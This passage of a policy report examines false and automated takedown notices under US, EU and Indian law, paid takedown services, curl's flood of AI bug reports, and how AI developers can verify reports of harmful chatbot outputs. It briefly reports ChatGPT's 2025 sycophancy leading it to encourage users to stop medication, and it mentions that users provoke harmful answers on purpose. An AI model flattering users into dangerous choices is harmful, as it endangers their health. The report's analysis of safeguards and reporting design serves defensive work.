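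Platforms can sue too, and they can see which accounts and payment details are linked. In 2019, YouTube sued Christopher Brady, whom it accused of filing false notices against people who made Minecraft videos and demanding money to withdraw the notices. He apologised and settled for $25,000. In 2023, Google sued Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien. It alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to target more than 117,000 web addresses with false notices, mainly to remove competitors from search results. Such a suit can stop a prolific abuser, but a platform has little financial reason to bring one over a false notice against a single blog post.

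These sums would deter few senders. Even if courts made 100 awards of $25,000 a year, far more than they do, the expected penalty would be about $16 for each of the roughly 160,000 videos that YouTube thought people had falsely claimed.

### When software writes the notice

Courts have not yet settled how "knowingly" applies to a notice that an AI system wrote and nobody read. A person or company still has to sign the notice and can be liable for what it says. But a signer who never looked at the target's page can truthfully say they did not know the claim was false. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* (2024) suggests that AI may give senders plausible deniability if they set up the system as well as they could.

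*Rossi* supports that defence, since the film studios' association had not looked for an actual film. *Lenz* makes it less secure. The original 2015 opinion called computer algorithms "a valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large volumes of content, according to The TMCA's *Ninth Circuit Does a Two-Step in “Dancing Baby” Case*. In 2016 the judges deleted that passage, along with a statement that considering fair use "need not be searching or intensive", but they did not ban automation. Copyright holders must therefore consider fair use without guidance on whether a program can do this for them.

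One way for the target of a notice to hold the sender liable is to prove wilful blindness, meaning that the sender believed there was a high probability that the use was fair and deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz could not prove that belief, because nothing suggested that Universal had suspected her video was fair use. A company that has just bought a notice-writing tool could make the same defence. The defence would be weaker if several hosts had complained that the tool misread parodies and the company had kept sending its notices without reading them.

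Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part in *Lenz*, would have made the test easier to meet. He argued that a sender makes a knowing misrepresentation when it knows that it has no basis for the claim, and cited an 1884 Supreme Court decision that treated reckless statements this way. The sender of a notice states that it has a good-faith belief, but if no human or program has assessed the use, the signer knows that nobody has formed one. This reading suits automated notices because it depends on what the sender did to check rather than what it suspected. But it is one judge's view, and a vendor could get around it by adding even a poor fair use step to its software.

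Courts showed some impatience with unchecked claims in 2026. In March, a California court allowed a claim against Take-Two, which makes the Grand Theft Auto games, partly because its takedown notice did not mention fair use. Goldman (2026) objects in *Do DMCA Takedown Notices Need to Expressly Refer to the Lack of Fair Use?* that the law does not require senders to mention it, and that Take-Two might have considered fair use without saying so. He advises senders to add a sentence saying they considered fair use and rejected it. A language model can add that sentence to a million notices, so including it would be very weak evidence that the sender had considered fair use.

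The other March ruling concerned 17 counter-notices that a lawyer had sent for an anonymous YouTube user, allegedly without watching the videos. The court held that this could amount to wilful blindness. Goldman points out that copyright owners send huge numbers of automated notices without looking at the material, and *Rossi* protects them. If other courts follow both rulings, a lawyer for the target of a notice could face more risk for not looking at the material than the company that had it removed.

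The sender of a notice that no one checked can also escape liability if the host doesn't act on it. Section 512(f) compensates people only for harm caused by a host relying on the false claim and acting on it. Automattic could not act on Enforcity's notices, so no uploader had lost anything, and the hours its staff spent reading them would probably not count either. Even a much clearer definition of "knowingly" would therefore not stop a flood of notices that hosts cannot act on.

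### Four other approaches

Newer laws for intimate images, digital imitations and illegal content make different choices about who carries the risk of a false report.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Digital Services Act (EU) | NO FAKES bill (US, 2025 version) | IT Rules (India, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Person pictured, or their representative | Anyone | Person imitated, or holder of the rights | Person pictured, or somebody acting for them |
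| What the sender declares | Good-faith belief that there was no consent | Good-faith belief that the notice is accurate and complete | Good-faith belief that the imitation is unauthorized | Nothing specified |
| Deadline | 48 hours | None fixed, but decisions must be timely | As soon as feasible | Two hours for intimate images |
| Target's appeal | None in the Act | To the platform, a dispute body or a court | Lawsuit within 14 days | To a government-appointed committee |
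| Penalty for a false report | None in the Act | Suspension of repeat offenders | $25,000 per notice, or actual damages if higher | None in the rules |
| Penalty for the operator | Up to $53,088 per violation | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to $750,000 per work | Loss of legal immunity |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act puts nearly all the risk on the platform. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove a reported intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the law, tells businesses that victims do not have to report each copy. It also suggests that platforms use hashing, which turns an image into a short code, to recognise the image if someone uploads it again. These features save victims a lot of work, but they also make a successful false request more powerful, since one form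 could remove every copy of a lawful picture and keep it from being uploaded again.

The sender signs the request but does not swear to it. The Act has no counter-notice process and no penalty for lying, and the FTC's guidance does not discuss false requests. A platform that expects to lose $10 by removing a lawful image and $53,088 by keeping an unlawful one would save money by removing any image with more than about a 0.02% chance of being unlawful.

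The Act also leaves unclear how much checking platforms may do. *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, sets out two readings of "valid request". A request might be valid once the sender has filled in everything the Act asks for, or only if the picture is actually a non-consensual intimate image, which would require platforms to assess it first. ZwillGen finds support for the second reading in the clause protecting platforms from liability for removals, which refers to facts that make the unlawful publication "apparent". A platform could use this reading to reject a request to remove a picture of a fully clothed politician, but it would be less help in a dispute about whether an adult had consented and later changed her mind.

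The evidence from the first months concerns enforcement more than misuse. The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, Reddit and Automattic, shortly before the deadline and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. It sent warning letters to companies on the first day, according to Mondaq. In June, the Department of Justice announced a criminal case over websites that allegedly published AI-made intimate images, and seized their domain names. Prosecutors used the Act's ban on publishing such images, so the case doesn't show how well the removal process works.

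In a marketing blog post for people who manage clients' reputations, Hartzer calls the Act a "strong legal lever" against damaging content. The post discusses content that qualifies under the Act and is not evidence that anyone has sent a false request. But platforms do not have to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so misuse could be common without appearing in official figures.

The Digital Services Act relies on platforms to punish people who send unfounded notices. Under Article 16, anyone can report illegal content, and a notice should include reasons, an exact location and a good-faith statement. Senders must usually give a name and an email address, but not when they report child sexual abuse. Under Article 23, an online platform must, after a warning, stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" ones. It must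 consider how many unfounded notices the sender has filed, what share of the sender's notices they make up, how serious they are and, where possible, the sender's intent.

This avoids the main weakness of Section 512(f), because the platform does not need to prove that anyone lied. It could suspend a company whose software kept reporting empty pages, even if the company sincerely trusted it. But a notice is manifestly unfounded only when a layperson could see the fault without real analysis, and a well-written false claim of defamation would not meet that definition. Someone who is suspended can also return with a new email address. Platforms must publish how many suspensions they impose, but a low number could mean either that few people abuse the system or that platforms seldom apply the rule.

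The NO FAKES bill, which US senators reintroduced in April 2025, would let people demand the removal of unauthorized digital imitations of their face or voice. Its fixed $25,000 penalty for false demands would solve one problem with Section 512(f), because a target would not have to prove a loss. In a March 2026 copyright case, the court rejected a Section 512(f) claim because the defendants could not show a loss of their own, only that another company's customers had returned stock to it. But the bill would still require proof that the sender knew the demand was false, and a target who wanted the material back, such as a parody maker, would have to go to court within 14 days, which is less time than many people need to find a lawyer.

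India has set the shortest deadline. In February 2026, it cut the time platforms have to act on a complaint about an intimate image, including a faked one, from 24 hours to two. Platforms that miss the deadline can lose their legal immunity for the content. Two hours is enough to look at one picture but not to hear from the person who posted it, and a small service would need someone on duty all night.

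### Whether speed or sanctions should come first

Victims' advocates argue that an intimate image does most of its harm soon after it appears, and that nobody can undo that harm. The victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a long overdue win", though it has doubts about enforcement. On this view, each extra requirement burdens somebody already in distress, while the target of a wrongful removal usually loses one picture for a time. An oath or the threat of damages could give an abuser another way to frighten his victim.

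There is strong evidence that removal should be fast. Truong and colleagues' simulation suggests that removal loses much of its effect within a day, which would make even a 48-hour deadline slow. The deadline may matter most when a platform would otherwise do nothing, as X did with the nudity reports in 2024, and a large fine could push such a platform to act.

More limited evidence also suggests that sanctions frighten victims. Respondents to the survey about unreported abuse mentioned lack of anonymity and fear of a ban, but no experiment has yet measured how many people would give up on reporting if the form mentioned perjury.

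Civil-liberties groups reply that a channel without penalties or appeals will attract people who want to silence somebody. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Her concern has some basis, because people make false copyright claims even though that system requires an oath and allows lawsuits, and they will probably also lie in a system that has neither. An appeal would at least let the target explain that a picture is a news photograph or that the person reporting it is not the person in it.

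The oath has the weakest record of the three safeguards these groups want. If prosecutors never enforce it, it mostly affects people who take oaths seriously. Senders of copyright notices already swear that they act for the owner, but Lumen still counted tens of thousands of fraudulent attempts to remove articles from Google.

The case for appeals is much stronger. Platforms reverse about 30% of the decisions that European users contest internally, which suggests that a simple form can correct many mistakes. But copying the DMCA's counter-notice into the TAKE IT DOWN Act would be dangerous, because a victim would then have to file a federal lawsuit within about two weeks or see the image return. Abusers could use this to threaten victims. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive a Motion to Dismiss* (Goldman, 2026) describes a case that survived such a motion in January 2026. A YouTube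 user alleged that the people who had copied his videos demanded $9,000 from him when they filed their counter-notices, and warned that YouTube might penalise his channel. If a reviewer decided appeals while the image stayed offline, targets would be protected and abusers could not make that threat.

Damages for false claims have compensated a few targets and stopped a few prolific abusers, mostly when a company with lawyers sued. They work badly against people who can't be found. If Congress added the NO FAKES penalty to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, someone who filed a false report under an invented name and a foreign email address would have little to fear. But a victim who reported a picture under her real name could face a $25,000 claim from the man who posted it, and even if she won, she would have to pay a lawyer to prove that she had told the truth.

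## Documented cases of AI-written and paid-for abuse

A right to sue is little help to someone who just wants her work restored and can't reach the company that had it removed. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes what happened to Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician who uploaded to YouTube a 50-second recording of herself performing "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain. The recording gained 125,000 views in four years. In October 2026 she found that YouTube had taken it down because a company, Media Nov Records, claimed to own it. She filed two counter-notices, and YouTube rejected both, saying it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason to object. YouTube told her to contact the copyright holder, but Media Nov did not answer her emails and its phone line did not seem to work.

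YouTube rejected both of Shokin's counter-notices, so the DMCA's deadline for restoring the video never started to run. YouTube had also rejected most of the counter-notices it received in late 2023.

Media Nov replied only after 404 Media, the news site that employs Gault, contacted it. The company blamed its spam folder for the delay, asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership, and withdrew its request minutes later, explaining that her video had not "received views". YouTube restored the recording about 24 hours later, according to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026). Media Nov never said which work in its catalogue had prompted the complaint, and it still threatened legal proceedings.

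The most likely explanation is a mistaken match. Loopmasters had unknowingly sold Shokin's voice in a sample pack, and dozens of electronic tracks used it. If Media Nov's catalogue includes one of those tracks, matching software would have detected her voice in both recordings but could not have determined which came first. Nobody has confirmed this, or even that software filed the claim. But Media Nov advertises automated takedowns and AI recognition, says it runs 500 channels, and had no obvious reason to want a short folk song offline.

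YouTube already had a reason to doubt Media Nov's claim, because Shokin uploaded the video about three years before the company was founded in 2025. A new company can buy old recordings, so the dates don't disprove the claim, but they would have justified YouTube in asking Media Nov for the kind of evidence YouTube later demanded from Shokin.

People can easily blame AI for cases it did not cause. Earlier in 2026, the folk musician Murphy Campbell had her voice cloned, and in a separate incident somebody used the Content ID access of Vydia, a music distributor, to claim copyright in her YouTube videos. Vydia released the claims and banned the user, and its founder said that AI had played no part in the claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). YouTube restricts Content ID to approved companies, but this protects people like Campbell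 only if those companies also check their own customers.

### News stories missing from Google Search

Press Gazette published its investigation into Clickout Media, a company that buys news sites and fills them with gambling links, on 25 March 2026. Google had removed the investigation from search results by 30 March, when Press Gazette asked for comment, and reinstated it the next day, according to *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026). A Search Engine Land article about the investigation also disappeared from the results and returned with it.

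Another complaint followed in June, from a sender called DRF Corp, about a Press Gazette article on the AI-generated reporters at three sports news sites that Clickout had bought. The supposed original was a month-old Reddit post about casinos, which is no longer online. In the notice, quoted in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026), DRF Corp accused Press Gazette of copying "our entire content word for word, including all images". The March notice contained the same words, so one sender may have written both, or different senders may have used the same template.

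Google could have caught the second notice by comparing it with earlier notices whose removals it had already reversed. The sender hadn't reworded the text, though a language model could easily have done so to get past that check. Opening the two links would have exposed the notice regardless of its wording. Google reinstated the article by 2 July.

DRF has filed more than 10,000 such requests, according to *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026). Google did not tell Press Gazette about either removal, and the publication learned of them from people who work in search marketing. Waugh also cites research suggesting that about 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million copyright requests a day. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would give each reviewer less than three seconds per request, so software must make most of the decisions.

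Google declined to comment to Waugh, but had previously said that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That may well be true, but it is no reassurance about senders without such a record. Pedro Dias, who worked on search quality at Google for six years, told Waugh that a business might send 1,000 claims and be satisfied if ten succeeded. His numbers were only an illustration, but that 1% is close to the 0.8% success rate in Lumen's count of fraudulent attempts to remove articles.

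Clickout stood to gain from both removals, but nobody has shown that it requested them, and Techdirt does not identify the sender. It is also unclear who was behind a series of removals during a congressional primary in Florida. The Sun Sentinel, a local newspaper, found that within three weeks Google had removed more than 100 articles mentioning the candidate Michael Carbonara or the primary. Voters could not have known which articles were missing. The requests came from British companies with no apparent connection to the stories. Carbonara's campaign denied any involvement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*.

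In October, the Helsinki Times (2026) reported that false notices had kept its pages and those of affiliated sites out of Google Search for months while its counter-notices sat in a queue. This is the newspaper's own account, but if it is accurate, a channel that can correct a mistake within a day of a press enquiry left similar mistakes uncorrected for months.

### Takedowns for sale

Some people who file complaints have no stake in the content they report and are paid by someone else to report it. In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a news outlet in Georgia, in response to three complaints from three accounts. One complainant said Monitori had copied his thumbnail images. When a reporter emailed him, posing as a customer who wanted a media outlet's videos removed, he asked for a link so he could quote a price.

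The man told the reporter that he worked from India and that his "agency" charged between $3,000 and $5,000, according to OCCRP. He said he didn't know who had ordered the attack on Monitori, because the order had come through another vendor. After the reporter identified herself, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video. YouTube restored the channel without commenting. It could have asked the man for the original thumbnails before removing anything. Even a large fine against him might never have affected the customer.

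Waugh saw dozens of profiles on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, that advertised cheaper copyright takedowns, for as little as 20 euros per request. Some of these sellers may do honest work for photographers and musicians, but others promise mass reporting and the removal of "defamatory" links. A small filing fee would raise the cheapest sellers' costs but would make little difference to a customer willing to spend $3,000.

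The Florida lawsuit between two publishers of dog photo books involves an alleged example of payment by results. The plaintiff, which trades as The Dog Book, accuses its rival of hiring a contractor to get The Dog Book's social media accounts banned. When Van der Sar reported on the case in November 2026, no court had tested the allegations and the defendants had not appeared.

According to the complaint, Meta received six copyright notices in early October against The Dog Book's Instagram posts, all in The Dog Book's own name, and acted on them. A man then contacted the bookseller, took responsibility for the notices, and said a client was paying him $1,000 to get the bookseller's Facebook and Instagram accounts banned. He offered to withdraw the notices if the bookseller took its pages offline for 30 hours, long enough for him to collect his fee. The bookseller tried this one weekend, but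 the man complained that the pages had come back after 18 hours and that he hadn't been paid.

If this account is true, appeals do little to deter such contractors, because a page that returns after three days has been offline long enough to serve their purpose. Meta also missed an obvious warning sign. An account holder can delete her own post without a copyright notice, so a notice in her name should prompt Meta to message the account and ask whether she sent it.

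The evidence about who hired the contractor is weaker. When the bookseller gave him a list naming the rival and its principals, he answered "Yes". But he was trying to make money from both sides and had good reason to tell the bookseller what it wanted to hear.

The same complaint describes coordinated flagging. Before the copyright notices, one of the rival's principals and others allegedly asked their Instagram followers to report The Dog Book "for scam/fraud". Instagram suspended the account on 7 September, citing its rules on account integrity. The rival's lawyer then agreed that the rival would stop calling The Dog Book a fraud, but Instagram disabled a replacement account the next day. The Dog Book's Facebook accounts were later reported more than 400 times for showing sexually explicit content. The bookseller says the accounts show only dogs, books and ordinary advertising, and puts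 its total losses at over $600,000.

A reviewer could dismiss the claim of sexual content by looking at the page, but its content, such as a picture of a spaniel, wouldn't show whether the bookseller delivers its books. Followers who flag a business at a rival's request probably don't know either, so 100 such flags may contain no more information than one. Meta could have asked for evidence, such as an unfulfilled order, before suspending the account. A public request to flag somebody is easy to trace, but an organiser using a private group chat would have left much less evidence.

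### One page and a whole website

In December 2024, itch.io, a site where independent developers sell games, was offline for hours because of a report about a single page. Leaf Corcoran, the site's founder, described it as a user's fan page for a video game based on Funko's toys. BrandShield, which uses AI to look for misuse of its clients' brands, detected the page and reported it to itch.io's web host and domain registrar. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024), Corcoran says the reports alleged fraud and phishing.

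Corcoran took down the page and told both companies. The host closed the case, but the registrar never replied, and several days later it disabled the entire domain. Corcoran assumes that nobody had closed the ticket and an automatic system acted when time ran out. He couldn't reach the registrar, so he complained on social media, and the site was back by the next morning. PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko* notes that developers who sell through the site also lost income.

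Funko and BrandShield both say they asked for one page to be removed, and they blame the registrar for the outage. Corcoran thinks BrandShield alleged phishing because that would get a faster response than a copyright complaint. BrandShield stands by its report, but senders have a reason to exaggerate this way. WP Engine, for instance, acted on every phishing notice it received in 2024 but on hardly any copyright notices.

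AI was involved only at the start of this case, when it detected the page. Much simpler software that counted days probably caused the most damage. Because a registrar can disable a domain but can't remove a single page from it, a registrar's mistakes affect everyone who uses the site. If anyone at the registrar had opened the reported address before disabling the domain, they would have found that the page had been gone for days.

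### From worthless reports to too many good ones

The clearest example of a flooded technical reporting channel comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data that runs on phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. The programme led to the discovery of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Usually, over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability.

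In 2025 that share fell below 5%, which curl's founder, Stenberg, blames largely on AI. *The pressure* and earlier posts on his blog describe a surge of obviously AI-generated reports, along with others whose senders had probably believed what a chatbot told them. Debunking them took a long time and wore the team down. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability, according to It's FOSS (2026).

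The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month. It also moved its reporting channel to the code-hosting site GitHub and repeated its policy of banning and publicly ridiculing people who sent worthless AI reports. Stenberg decided against charging a fee, because handling international payments would be a burden and the fee would deter some people with real findings. He also did not try to ban AI, and by then he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

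Reports fell substantially in February. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports or label those written by AI. Reports then surged again. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless AI reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI.

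In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Taking 30 a month as the current rate, his figures give these rough estimates:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a month | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15–16% | Under 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities a month | 1 | Under 1 | 5 |
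| Other reports a month | 6 | Over 14 | 25 |

The share of reports that described a real vulnerability returned to its 2024 level, but the team still had about four times as many reports that did not describe one as in 2024. Many of these were useful because they described ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of all reports in 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Including the real vulnerabilities, nearly three in five reports gave the team something to fix.

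Good reports also take more work. For each confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg has to assess how serious it is, write a fix, find when the flaw first appeared and draft a public advisory. He wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on this, and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

The pressure continued into the autumn. In June, 18 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release planned for 14 October would fix 22, and that the project brought it forward by a few weeks because one of them was "rather significant". A cap on reports might have delayed the discovery of that flaw, and criminals can use the same AI tools to look for it.

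When curl returned to HackerOne without paying rewards, the worthless reports did not come back, which suggests that money had attracted many of the senders. It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to ending the rewards, because AI tools were also getting better and may have turned some bad reports into good ones. Rewards alone can't explain the original flood, because reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

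After curl, other projects seem to have experienced the second kind of flood. Stenberg polled maintainers on the social network Mastodon and found the same trend at dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Overloaded maintainers may have been more likely to answer, so the poll doesn't show how widespread the problem is. There is less evidence about commercial bug-bounty platforms. Submissions to Bugcrowd rose sharply, for instance, but that doesn't show how many were valid.

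Removing rewards and banning repeat offenders can reduce worthless reports, but a project with too many valid reports needs more people to handle them. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, though he doesn't expect much to change.

It would also help if people reported ordinary bugs on curl's public bug tracker instead of to its security team. When curl's team examined 45 findings from an AI scanner, it confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Reporting ordinary bugs publicly might spare the security team about 13 reports a month, but someone who misjudges a finding could publish a real vulnerability before the team can fix it.

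Reports of intimate images and stolen songs may not improve in the same way. Someone who suspects a flaw in curl can use an AI tool to run the code and check that the flaw is real before reporting it. No tool can test consent or ownership this way, so better AI could make false reports in those channels more convincing without making honest ones easier to prove.

### Why these cases became public

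These cases show how particular checks can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. Most became public because the target had an audience or could get a journalist's attention. Press Gazette and Monitori publish news, and Corcoran could appeal to a large community of gamers. The curl case is public because Stenberg writes about his work in unusual detail.

Publicity may also have shortened the harm. Media Nov ignored Shokin until a reporter called, and Google restored the first Press Gazette article the day after the publication asked about it. A little-known blogger might wait much longer, or never learn why her visitors had stopped coming. But mistakes that a platform corrects within an hour seldom make the news, so the published cases could also make the typical delay look longer than it is.

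Plagiarism Today, whose author runs a takedown service, argues that mistaken automated notices make the news because they are so unusual. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told OCCRP that people underestimate copyright abuse because other users can't see it. Both could be right. If one in 1,000 of the web addresses reported to Bing in the first half of 2026 had been reported by mistake, that would still be about 255,000 mistakes.

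Waugh mentions research suggesting that a third of journalists in the global south or in exile have been targets of false copyright notices. This is closer to a measure of how often the abuse happens, but it is a share of journalists rather than of notices, and its accuracy depends on how the researchers found those journalists.

Checking a random sample of DRF's requests would be more informative than collecting another dozen news stories. Lumen publishes notices that Google receives, so a researcher could pick 200 of the 10,000 requests at random, open both addresses in each, and count how many of the reported pages had copied the claimed original. That would estimate DRF's error rate to within about seven percentage points. The researcher would have to do this soon, because the pages may disappear. The Reddit post that Press Gazette had supposedly copied was already gone when Ponsford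 looked for it.

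## Channels for AI flaws, incidents and harmful outputs

A report about a chatbot may have no web page to check, whereas anyone can test one of DRF's copyright requests by opening two pages, if both still exist. For example, a developer might receive a screenshot of its chatbot telling a teenager to stop taking prescribed medicine. The sender could have edited the screenshot or fabricated it. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message that asked the chatbot to play a reckless doctor. The developer may not be able to reproduce the answer by asking the same question, because the chatbot's answers vary between attempts and the developer may have updated it since.

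A report of a harmful answer can be accurate even if the sender provoked the answer. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that it encouraged users to stop taking their medication. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) says that people posted dangerous answers they had deliberately provoked, as well as others from ordinary use. A provoked answer makes a legitimate flaw report if the sender includes the prompts, because it shows what other users could get from the system. Without the prompts, the same answer could be mistaken for a report of an incident in which a chatbot endangered a patient. A form can reduce this confusion by asking for the whole conversation and whether the sender was testing the system.

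A developer that receives a complaint about its own chatbot runs the reporting channel and is also the target of the complaint, whereas a web host that receives a copyright notice decides between two other parties. The developer holds the best evidence but has an interest in dismissing the complaint. A regulator or an independent database has less reason to dismiss it but usually can't see the evidence.

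### Logs, links and repeated trials

A developer's server logs are the best evidence that a conversation took place. To find the conversation in the logs, the developer needs a session identifier, or at least the time, the model version and how the sender accessed the model. Claude, for example, is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared reporting forms and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a text box. Developers told the researchers that they wanted something more reliable than a typed identifier, such as an automatically generated link to the session.

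A log can show that the chatbot wrote the words in a screenshot, but not that anybody acted on them. There may also be no log if the user deleted the conversation or ran a downloadable model on a home computer.

Logs pose the greatest privacy risk of the three methods. A conversation about medicine may reveal a diagnosis, and its log may be stored with months of unrelated chats. Removing names does not fully protect users because, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from pseudonymised data. Keeping every log for years in case somebody complains would impose that risk on millions of people who never send a report. A developer could instead delete logs quickly by default, preserve a session when its user reports it, and ask the user for permission to read only that session.

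Share links let people outside the company check a conversation. The user creates a copy on the developer's website, which is much harder to fake than a screenshot. But the copy may not show saved preferences or memories that shaped the answer, and anyone who obtains the link can read it. In 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in search engines, and OpenAI withdrew the option that made them searchable. A digitally signed file would be safer, because the user could show it to one reviewer, who could confirm that nobody had altered the text since the developer signed it.

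Repeated trials need no access to anyone's account. The reviewer enters the reported prompts many times and counts the bad answers. If the chatbot gives a bad answer with probability r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − r)ⁿ

A developer that tries a reported prompt 20 times and sees nothing wrong hasn't refuted the report, because a fault that appears 5% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 trials. The developer would need 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once, and 299 if the fault appeared 1% of the time. Even a 1% fault would produce about 10,000 bad answers for every million people who asked the question.

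Trials work only if the reviewer can use the same version of the model. They also expose any personal details in the prompts, and removing those details may remove the cause of the bad answer. Trials don't show whether the sender actually received the answer, so they suit flaw reports better than incident reports.

An independent panel could reduce the developer's conflict of interest. Longpre and colleagues mention an exercise at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, in which participants had to support their flaw reports with statistics and a separate panel settled disputes. That worked for an organised event with willing participants. Using a panel for every complaint about a chatbot would be expensive, but an operator could reserve it for serious reports that the developer rejects.

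Some evidence should not be sent with a report. Possessing a sexual image of a child can be a crime even if an AI system made it and the sender only wants to report it. Few of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined warn senders about this. Their own form asks about such material at the start and, if the sender has any, stops the ordinary report and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

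### When the remedy is a filter

A developer has no hosted item to remove when someone complains about a model's output, so it may instead filter what the model can write. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain people's names. These people included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a sexual harassment allegation. Both had complained publicly in 2023, and those complaints probably led to the blocks.

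ChatGPT's name filter stopped the false claims, but it also blocked every other answer that contained a listed name. ChatGPT could not summarise Turley's articles or help a different Brian Hood write a job application. Anyone could have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a web page by putting one of the names on it. Blocking a name also hides accurate criticism, so a politician with an embarrassing record would have a reason to make up a false answer and report it in the hope of getting their name blocked.

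The first name to draw attention because ChatGPT would not write it was David Mayer, which many people share. After thousands of people had noticed the fault, OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could write it again within days. Someone with an unusual name might have had to prove alone that ChatGPT would not mention them.

A narrower remedy would target the false statement. The developer could ask the model a few hundred questions about Hood before and after the change, and count how often it repeats the bribery claim and how often it refuses a harmless request. The refusal count matters because blocking all answers about Hood would also eliminate the bribery claim. The developer should also set a date to review the filter, since a newer model may no longer make the mistake.

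### One report, many recipients

People who find a flaw often don't know where to send it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations, incident databases and the OECD, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and some posted what they found on social media instead.

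The forms ranged from 7 fields, in OpenAI's security form run by Bugcrowd, to 53, in the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when a flaw probably affected several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues looked at most of the forms in the second half of 2025, so some may have changed.

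Their alternative, FLARE-AI, first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether somebody could deliberately exploit the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which later questions appear. The sender can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The sender can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the sender names a model, the software suggests which organisations to notify and converts the report into their formats.

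The argument for lowering barriers to reporting is strong when one flaw affects many products. A technique that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often defeats others, and the person who found it now has to fill in a different form for each company. Automated detection doesn't make such people unnecessary. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Longpre and colleagues improved the wording and layout of the FLARE-AI form through tests with security researchers, but they have not yet measured whether it produces more valid reports or how it affects reporting rates and triage.

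Sending one report to many organisations at once saves honest senders time, but it also multiplies the work that false reports create. If somebody sends 1,000 false reports to one developer and each takes five minutes to review, the developer loses 83 hours. If each report goes to 20 organisations and each reviews it separately, the total loss is 1,667 hours, with no extra writing by the attacker. A small database might be worst affected, because it would receive as many false reports as Google with far fewer reviewers. Far fewer reports, sent to one project, overwhelmed the maintainers of curl.

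Longpre and colleagues acknowledge part of this risk, writing that dissemination "could be abused without proper access controls". Security researchers also warned them that reports differing only slightly in their prompts or outputs could flood the system. They argue that voluntary adoption and a design that stores no reports centrally reduce some of the risks. Central storage would give criminals a list of unrepaired flaws to steal. But a system that keeps no record of past reports can't detect that one sender has submitted 500 in an hour, so each recipient has to discover the flood for itself.

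The security researchers suggested software that detects reports with similar meaning as well as identical wording. It should group similar reports without deleting them. Forty reports of the same dangerous answer may come from one attacker using a language model or from forty users with the same problem. A reviewer can investigate the group once before deciding.

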